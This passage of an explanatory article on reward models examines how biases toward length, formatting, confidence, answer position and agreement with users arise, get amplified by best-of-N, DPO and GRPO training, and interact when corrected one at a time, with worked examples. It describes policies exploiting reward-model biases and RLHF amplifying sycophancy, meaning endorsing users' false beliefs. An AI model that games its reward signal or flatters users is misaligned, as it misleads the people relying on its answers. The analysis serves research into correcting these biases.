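# Correcting several overlapping biases in reward models at once

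## What a reward model is and what counts as a bias in it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that turns a language model that can only continue text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a formula for a good one, so developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model (the policy) to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

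Reward models also often give higher scores for attributes other than quality, such as length, bullet points and bold type, a confident tone, or agreement with the user. These attributes tend to occur together in real responses, and correcting one bias can push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalising length during training made the policy's answers shorter but also overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions. Researchers have proposed subtracting the biases from the scores, retraining the reward model, changing its training objective or editing its internals.

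### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and one that the annotator rejected. The labels are noisy because annotators disagree. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting ceiling on accuracy for several older preference datasets at 60 to 70%.

Write x for a prompt together with a response, and r(x) for its score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

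P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = exp r(x₁) / (exp r(x₁) + exp r(x₂)) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x_chosen) − r(x_rejected)).

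The loss on a pair is log 2, about 0.693, when both responses get the same score, and it falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights.

This loss does not depend on why the annotator chose a response. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A model given only which response is longer could cut its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by scoring the longer response about 0.41 higher. The model will learn this shortcut in training whether or not the annotators' reasons involved length.

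The loss also contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 4.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Most reward models are language models with a small addition at the end, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. The network reads the prompt and response and produces, at the last token, a hidden representation h, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. A linear layer, the reward head, turns this list into the score:

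r(x) = w·h(x) + b₀

The weights w come from training, and the constant b₀ cancels in every comparison. An attribute such as length can affect the score only by shifting h in a direction with a nonzero component along w. Methods that edit a reward model's internals therefore act on h or w.

A reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used one publicly available reward model to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, which is 0.18 above the correct one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a predicted preference of only about 54.5% for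 the longer, wrong sentence.

### How a small bias grows in use

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the lead makes no difference, so if the three sentences about the cat were the candidates, the long wrong one would win every time. A larger N tends to select a response with a larger undeserved part in its score, even though the reward model stays the same. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming that quality and the undeserved part are independent and normally distributed across responses, and that the undeserved part accounts for a fifth of the score's variance. Picking the best of 4 then raises the undeserved part by about 0.46 of its standard deviation on average, and picking the best of 16 raises it by about 0.79. Quality rises by more, which is why the method is still useful.

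Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a fixed reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to work without a separate reward model, but a reward model can supply the labels. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and used the highest-scored response as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. Pairs built this way will tend to differ strongly in whatever the reward model over-rewards. The labels also omit the size of the score difference, so a response that won by 0.1 points because of its formatting gets the same label as one that won by three points on substance.

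Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response receives an advantage, for which *DAPO* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose four responses are equally good, but the two slightly longer ones score 4.52 and the other two score 4.50. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the longer responses get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones get −1, as large as if the scores had differed by several points. The policy then generates new responses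 that are somewhat longer on average, and the process repeats over hundreds of steps.

However, the reward model is not always the cause when responses get longer after GRPO. *OR Else* (2026) notes that earlier work on a variant named Dr. GRPO traced some of the growth in length to GRPO's own objective. Correcting the reward model's scores would not remove that part of the growth.

### What the size of a reward does

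A policy trained on the score alone could drift towards strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

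optimal policy(response) ∝ reference policy(response) × exp(r/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt, the odds of the first against the second change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). The effect of a difference in reward therefore depends on its size relative to β. With β = 0.1, the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat, which leads by 0.18, has its odds against the correct answer multiplied by about six. With β = 0.02, the value in the training run that Lamparth and colleagues report, the same lead would multiply those odds by about 8,000, although a real run may stop well short of the optimum.

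Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. This makes bias corrections harder to study, because subtracting a bias usually also changes the overall spread of the scores. Some of the change in the policy's behaviour may then come from a stronger or weaker push away from the reference policy rather than from removing the bias. GRPO is a partial exception because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change its advantages. Under GRPO, the effect of a bias depends on its size relative to the spread of scores within each group.

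### Attributes, biases and the additive decomposition

An attribute is any property of a response that one can express as a number. Huang and colleagues write it as c(x). In their main experiments c(x) was the length in characters, and in a further test it was the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. They assume that the score splits into two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

A reward model's score for a response x is the sum of r*(x), the score the response deserves, and b(c(x)), the undeserved credit, which depends only on the attribute c(x). The difference between two responses' scores is therefore the sum of a deserved difference, r*(x₁) − r*(x₂), and an undeserved one, b(c(x₁)) − b(c(x₂)). Reward calibration estimates the undeserved difference and subtracts it.

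With several attributes, b becomes a function of all of them. It may be a plain sum, with one term for length and another for bold type. It may also contain interactions, for example if bold headings raise the reward more in a long answer than in a short one. Even in a plain sum, the terms are hard to tell apart when the long answers are nearly always the formatted ones.

The equation does not determine how much of the score belongs in b, because adding any function of length to r* and subtracting it from b leaves every observed score unchanged. Choosing a split requires an assumption about how quality relates to the attribute. Huang and colleagues assume that the difference in r* between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths, which means that longer answers are no better on average. That is a strong assumption, and how reasonable it is depends on the attribute.

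Lamparth and colleagues define an attribute as spurious if expected true quality does not change with it when the prompt and the other attributes are held fixed. The choice between dashes and asterisks in a list would probably qualify, but length often does not, because extra words may carry either needed detail or padding. A person who asks how to install a program may need the step that a short answer leaves out, while a person who asks for the capital of France gains nothing from three further sentences. A correction that removes all dependence on length will therefore penalise the detail along with the padding. There is also no correct length to aim for in general. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length of an answer is ill-defined for many queries.

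In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) offer a workable standard: length should not affect a reward model's score when correctness is the same. They tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, preparing a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words) for each. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. A gap in either direction counts as a bias, and several recent reward models penalise verbosity. The standard suits mathematics, where lengthening an answer need not change whether it is right. It is harder to apply to advice or explanation, where the extra words may improve the answer.

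Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should rank answers by both correctness and expressed confidence: a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged incorrect answer, and a plain incorrect answer last. A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. But a correction of the form b(c(x)) shifts the scores of all hedged answers by the same amount, so it can produce this order only if the reward model already penalises hedging more in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

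Reward calibration is easy to confuse with probability calibration, an older use of the term. A model has good probability calibration if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators choose that response 70% of the time. A reward model can have perfect probability calibration and still have a strong bias. If annotators favour padded answers, a model that matches their choices will too, and reward calibration will make its predictions of those choices worse.

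### The tests

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 prompts in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which is better for a verifiable reason. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives the better response the higher score, and random scoring would reach 50%. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models of that time, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

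RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, presents every correct and incorrect response in three styles (concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares each correct version with each incorrect one. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy split, the styles match in the normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the hard split. A model that relies on length or Markdown therefore does well on the easy split and badly on the hard one, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains. None of the versions is both short and formatted, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether the effects of length and formatting are additive.

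AlpacaEval tests the policy instead of the reward model. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. Asking one model to be verbose instead of concise raised its ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length still has some effect, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a model whose length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The regression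 has no term for formatting, tone or agreement with the user, so a policy that replaced length with any of these could still raise its length-controlled win rate.

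## Where the biases come from and how large they are

### From annotators' choices to the training data

People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two language models a question and pick the better reply. The preferred replies averaged 192 words and the others 160. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words. Both people and GPT-4 also tended to prefer bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger.

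These differences are consistent with good judgment, since the longer reply may have been more useful and a list may have suited the question. But the training loss doesn't depend on the reason for a choice, so the reward model can learn to score replies higher just for being longer or containing a list.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for similar imbalances in the Skywork preference data, which developers have used to train many of the strongest open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model whose only input was whether a response was a list would minimise its loss by scoring lists about 0.64 higher than prose. If its only input was whether a response contained jargon,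 it would score jargon about 0.18 higher than plain language. A real reward model also processes the content, so it could give these features less credit, or more if they are easier to detect than the quality that came with them.

The rating procedure also seems to affect formatting bias. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rates each response separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average is treated as preferred. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting preferences there than in datasets based on a single overall choice between responses. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the rating procedure is only a likely explanation.

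### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues measured formatting bias in the models themselves by taking responses that contained a given pattern, such as bold type or a link, and removing only that pattern. The original and edited responses form a counterfactual pair, meant to differ in one attribute. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and recorded how often each model favoured the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. An unbiased model would favour that version about 50% of the time.

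| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias are open reward models with about eight billion parameters each. All three favour bold type, but their biases differ on most other patterns, and FsfairX penalises the emojis that GPT-4 Turbo favours. A correction for "formatting" therefore has to fit the particular reward model and pattern. ArmoRM rates several aspects of quality separately, which may explain why it is nearly neutral on lists and emojis, but it has the strongest preference for bold type. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned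 to remove several biases unrelated to format. Its win rate for bold type is 18 points lower than that of FsfairX, but its win rate for lists is higher, at 84% compared with 68.5%. These win rates measure how often a pattern raised the score, and each increase may have been very small.

A small amount of data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold type or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, around 100 pairs at most, the win rate for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of bold pairs instead raised the win rate for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. Pairs like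 these are unusually effective because the loss on them can fall only if the model gives the format a higher score. In ordinary data, differences in format come with differences in content, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias in existing reward models comes from pairs like these.

The starting figure of 57.5% for bold type is odd, since that reward model's preference training data contained no bold text. The preference for bold may have come from the underlying language model, although some of it could be chance, given only 200 test pairs. When the researchers used this supposedly clean reward model to label data for DPO, the resulting policy still wrote more bold type and lists than before.

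The best recent reward models depend less on style. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is right on 88.9% of the easy comparisons and 42.1% of the hard ones. The later Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.0% and 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 97.6% and 93.5%. The smallest model in the same series, with 0.6 billion parameters, still drops from 90.3% to 54.8%. RM-Bench leaves out some formatting attributes, such as the number of paragraphs, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes among its five style-related biases and measures by counting line breaks.

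### Five biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one based on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. The Skywork models share a training procedure but start from different language models, and the one based on Llama led RewardBench 2 at the time. They looked for biases involving length, expressed uncertainty, the position of an answer, agreement with the user, and similarity to a particular model's style. All five biases appeared in all four newer models, although the length bias had changed direction on mathematics.

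| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
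| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

**Length.** On the grade-school mathematics problems, DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but picked it 84% of the time when it was verbose. The newer models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was verbose instead of concise. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, so mistakes in the added steps could account for some of the drop.

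The same four models still tend to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, where the rank correlation between score and length ranges from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of that correlation may exist because longer answers are better, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a length correction fitted on one kind of task could have the wrong sign on another.

**Uncertainty.** The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On mathematics, the Skywork Llama model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one about 73% of the time, and above a hedged wrong one over 99% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to leave out its doubts even where it is usually wrong. The one clear exception was Ai2's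 model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score in 62.6% of cases. DeBERTa could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so its small loss of accuracy is not evidence of fairness.

**Position.** The question lists several options, and only the position of the correct one changes. When the options were written in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the difference was only 1.8 points. The newer models favoured the first option, while DeBERTa favoured the last.

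**Agreement with the user.** The researchers added a suggestion to the question ("I think the answer is ...") and kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, even the best model scored the user's answer highest in 24% of cases. The rate was 58% for Ai2's model and 31% for one of Skywork's. Both build on Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward training probably explains much of the difference. Models that resist wrong suggestions are still influenced by the user. When the suggestion was correct, the Skywork Qwen3 8B model scored it highest in 96% of cases, although it should have done so in all of them because it had already answered those questions correctly.

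**Model style.** Fein and colleagues tested whether a response scores higher when a particular language model would have been likely to write it. For 4,800 responses, they computed the log-probability per byte under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other models to correct for text that is predictable in general. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's scores and the measure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

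This last result is harder to interpret than the others because the measure doesn't hold quality fixed. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Skywork models penalised text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models, but text typical of a stronger model may be better. Reward models also didn't consistently favour the model they came from. The scores of the Skywork Qwen3 8B model had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B.

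### Searching for unlisted biases

Such a test can find only biases that someone thought to look for. Several projects from 2026 automate the search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases in ordinary English and refine them over repeated rounds. The search recovered known biases and also found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours responses with hallucinated content or with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to check for.

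*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for the scores of individual response pairs and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. Attaching a number to doubt may therefore raise this model's scores, although Fein and colleagues found that a plain admission of doubt lowered the scores of their models. This contrast is only a guess, because the reward models differ and 50 pairs is a small sample. Fine-tuning reward models against the six candidates improved their results on two bias benchmarks, which is some evidence that the candidates matter.

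*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar search to preference data instead of a reward model. In RewardBench 2, it finds that length thresholds, the number of list items and counts of formatting markers predict which response is labelled as better. In the Safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, so they predict the label almost perfectly. These labels may be correct, since refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request. But a reward model could do well on that section by recognising apologies, and a correction that removed this shortcut could lower its benchmark accuracy without making the model worse. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

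Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also do without a preset list. They use the reward model as its own adversary to find responses on which it fails, then use those responses to repair it.

### How training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. It often increases during preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this should happen. Suppose a prompt expresses a false belief, and a share p of the starting policy's responses agree with it while the rest correct it. Because the optimal policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), the share that agrees becomes

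new share = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If 20% of responses agree at the start, each agreeing response scores 0.07 higher than each correction, and β is 0.1, then m₁ is about twice m₀ and the share rises to 33%. If only 1% agree at the start, the same reward gap raises the share to just 2%. A policy that already corrects the user reliably is therefore much less exposed to a biased reward model.

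The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can make m₁ larger than m₀ even when agreeing responses score lower on average. A reward model could therefore pass a test of average scores and still increase sycophancy under strong optimisation. Best-of-N with a large N has a similar weakness.

The reward gap can come from the annotators. Shapira and colleagues consider all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. Because the average uses log-odds, strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If annotators favour agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Weak optimisation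 would then reduce sycophancy a little, even though annotators usually favoured agreement.

Annotators may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. It would be worth testing, because having someone else rate the responses is a fairly simple change to data collection.

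The researchers measured how common the reward gap is. For each factual question, they added a user's mistake, generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored the responses with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, and whether sycophancy rises overall depends on whether the increases in the first group outweigh the decreases in the second. One limitation is that the responses came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ more clearly than a policy's ordinary responses would.

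### Which biases people share

If a reward model has copied a bias from its annotators, more labels of the same kind will not remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on five attributes, which were length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones). For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of the attribute, then rewrite the result to contain less. They compared only the two rewrites, so that both versions would have the side effects of rewriting. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored each pair, and three people judged it.

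They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute gets the higher score

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions

The ideal skew is the human rate, which may not be 50%, and the ideal miscalibration is zero. A reward model can match the human skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people and the model each choose the flattering version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews are equal and miscalibration is 100%.

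Average miscalibration was 39.4%. For structure, the reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and miscalibration was only about 13%. For length, they chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they had no general preference for jargon, but people chose it in only 20.9%. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. But three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. This matters for reward models because developers also use such judges to label training data.

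The human judgments are noisy. Annotators' agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. Three people choosing at random would average 75% if none of them declared a tie. Miscalibration on these two attributes is therefore weak evidence that the reward model was wrong on a given pair, and the overall rates are more informative. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 86%, but three of the paper's authors did that labelling.

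The pairs also don't isolate each bias as well as the design intends. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a list of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, perhaps partly because they prefer lists.

With these cautions, people clearly share the reward models' preference for lists and agreement with the user, and also for bold type, judging by the Chatbot Arena choices. Annotators chose longer and more technical responses in ordinary data, where length and jargon come with more information or expertise, but mostly rejected them when either attribute was added alone. The reward models seem to have learned to prefer length and jargon even without the added information or expertise. The preference for vagueness appears to originate in the models. The data that Zhang and colleagues examined also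 show no human preference for emojis and links to match GPT-4's. The biases involving redundant spacing and the order of the options probably originate in the models too, though Fein and colleagues compared position effects with correct answers and not with human choices.

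## Why correcting one bias at a time fails when biases overlap

Most of the measurements so far were of one bias at a time. During training, however, every response has a length, a format, a tone and an attitude to the user's opinion, and the policy can change all of them together. Correcting the length bias can therefore make training favour formatting or confidence more strongly, less strongly or as strongly as before, depending on how the biases overlap.

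### Three forms of overlap

Response attributes can correlate. For example, long answers tend to contain more lists and headings than short ones, so measuring the effect of length alone also captures part of the effect of formatting. The correlation is a property of the set of responses, not of the reward model. It can be strong in the audit data (the fixed set of responses on which researchers measure the biases) and weak or even negative in the responses a policy later produces.

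Attributes can also share part of the reward model's internal representation. Suppose that one unit of extra length shifts the hidden representation h by 1 in a direction u, and that one unit of extra formatting shifts it by 0.6 along u and by 0.8 along a perpendicular direction v. Suppose also that the reward head adds 0.5 points per unit along u and subtracts 0.2 points per unit along v. One unit of formatting then raises the score by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14. Deleting everything along u removes the length bias, but the same unit of formatting now lowers the score by 0.16. This would happen even if length and formatting were uncorrelated in the responses.

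Lamparth and colleagues point to a case of this kind in image classification. A method called HEX removed a representation of texture, but that representation also contained information about what the picture showed, and accuracy fell. In reward models, it is harder to establish that one representation carries two kinds of information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds the neurons for each attribute by correlating their activations with that attribute. A neuron that responds only to length will also correlate with the number of paragraphs, because longer answers have more of them. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for five attributes together, they hoped accuracy would rise on pairs in which the better response had fewer paragraphs, but it fell by about a point. They suspect that the interventions interfere with one another, but the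 change is too small to be strong evidence.

Finally, the effect of one attribute may depend on another. Suppose the reward contains 0.5L + 0.5F + 0.3LF, where L and F are length and formatting in standard deviations from their averages. An extra unit of length then raises the score by 0.8 in a heavily formatted answer (F = 1) and by 0.2 in a plain one (F = −1). Subtracting 0.5L leaves a reward of 0.3 per unit of length in formatted answers and a penalty of 0.3 in plain ones. If the two types are equally common, the reward and penalty cancel on average, and an overall check would not detect the remaining length bias.

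When effects don't add, the measured size of a bias also depends on which responses the researcher uses. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which even the sign changes. Their reward contains an attribute and its square. The coefficient they measure for the attribute is 1.00 on audit data where the attribute averages 0, and −1.40 on data where it averages −1.5. A correction fitted to the second set of data would increase the reward for the attribute instead of reducing it. Something similar may explain why the length bias that Fein and colleagues measured changed direction between mathematics and RewardBench 2.

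### Length and sycophancy

The direction of a correlation between two attributes can be hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended replies from eight language models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had found the poster at fault in every case, so a reply that endorsed the poster was probably sycophantic. Replies that a language model labelled as endorsing were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, controlling for the replying model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). One plausible reason is that only disagreement needs an explanation. A penalty on length would then favour replies that endorse the poster.

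The result depends on the measure of sycophancy. When the researchers measured endorsement by separately asking the models for a simple verdict on each poster, the difference in length was only 15 characters, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

The correlation between length and sycophancy probably also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight variants of Google's Gemini models 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, and had a Gemini model score the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. Responses to demands for praise of the user's intellect or abilities averaged 3.27, while responses to requests for help with unethical plans averaged 1.72. Praise may well take extra words, while excusing someone's conduct may take fewer. In that case, a length penalty would reduce the flattery but encourage the excuses, and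 a single correlation between length and sycophancy would hide both effects.

Sycophancy also overlaps with quality. In Keough's data, responses that scored worse for sycophancy also tended to score worse for truthfulness. The rank correlation was 0.40 overall, rising from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over three generations of Gemini. The same judge gave both scores, so part of the correlation may come from the judge marking down the same responses on both scales. If the trend is real, a sycophancy correction that suits one generation's responses may be too strong or too weak for the next.

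### Length and formatting: a worked example

Let length L and formatting F have a correlation of 0.6 across the audit data, again with each measured in standard deviations from its average. Let the reward be

reward = quality + 0.5L + 0.5F

and let quality be independent of both attributes, so that the last two terms are pure bias.

A researcher who considers only length will fit a straight line of reward against L. Its slope is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, because a response that is one standard deviation longer also has, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more formatting. Subtracting 0.8L leaves

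quality − 0.3L + 0.5F.

This corrected reward has no correlation with length in the audit data, since −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so it would pass a check for length bias. But the correction treated reward that came from formatting as if it came from length. Among responses with the same formatting, each extra unit of length now lowers the reward by 0.3 points.

Under the original reward, a long plain response (L = 1, F = −1) tied with a short formatted one (L = −1, F = 1). The correction lowers the long plain response's score by 0.8 and raises the short formatted one's by 0.8, so the short formatted response now scores 1.6 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives it a predicted preference of 83%, even though the two responses are equally good.

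Subtracting 0.5L instead removes exactly the length term and leaves quality + 0.5F. The formatting bias is still intact, so the short formatted response leads by 1.0. The responses originally tied because the two biases cancelled, and removing either one exposes the other. Of the 1.6 points above, 1.0 therefore comes from exposing the formatting bias and 0.6 from penalizing length too heavily.

The cruder correction, subtracting 0.8L, still looks better on the audit data. The variance of the undeserved part of the score starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.16, compared with 0.25 after the more exact correction of 0.5L. This happens because length predicts formatting fairly well in that data. If both attributes follow a normal distribution, about 70% of the responses are either longer and more formatted than average or shorter and plainer. When a long formatted response (L = 1, F = 1) is compared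 with a short plain one (L = −1, F = −1), the cruder correction reduces the undeserved lead from 2.0 to 0.4, while the more exact one reduces it only to 1.0. The cruder correction's errors are larger on the less common combinations (long and plain, or short and formatted), and a policy can learn to produce those.

### Linear reliance

Lamparth and colleagues call the coefficient of 0.5 the linear reliance of the reward on length. It comes from regressing the reward on all the listed attributes together:

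g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

Here Φ is the list of attribute values for a response, r is its reward, and E is the average over the audit data. E[Φr] measures how each attribute varies with the reward, and E[ΦΦᵀ] measures how the attributes vary with one another. In the example, E[Φr] is (0.8, 0.8), the same slopes that two separate regressions would give. Multiplying it by the inverse of E[ΦΦᵀ], the correlation matrix, gives (0.5, 0.5).

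Their standard single-attribute correction subtracts the term for one attribute i:

r′(x) = r(x) − gᵢφᵢ(x)

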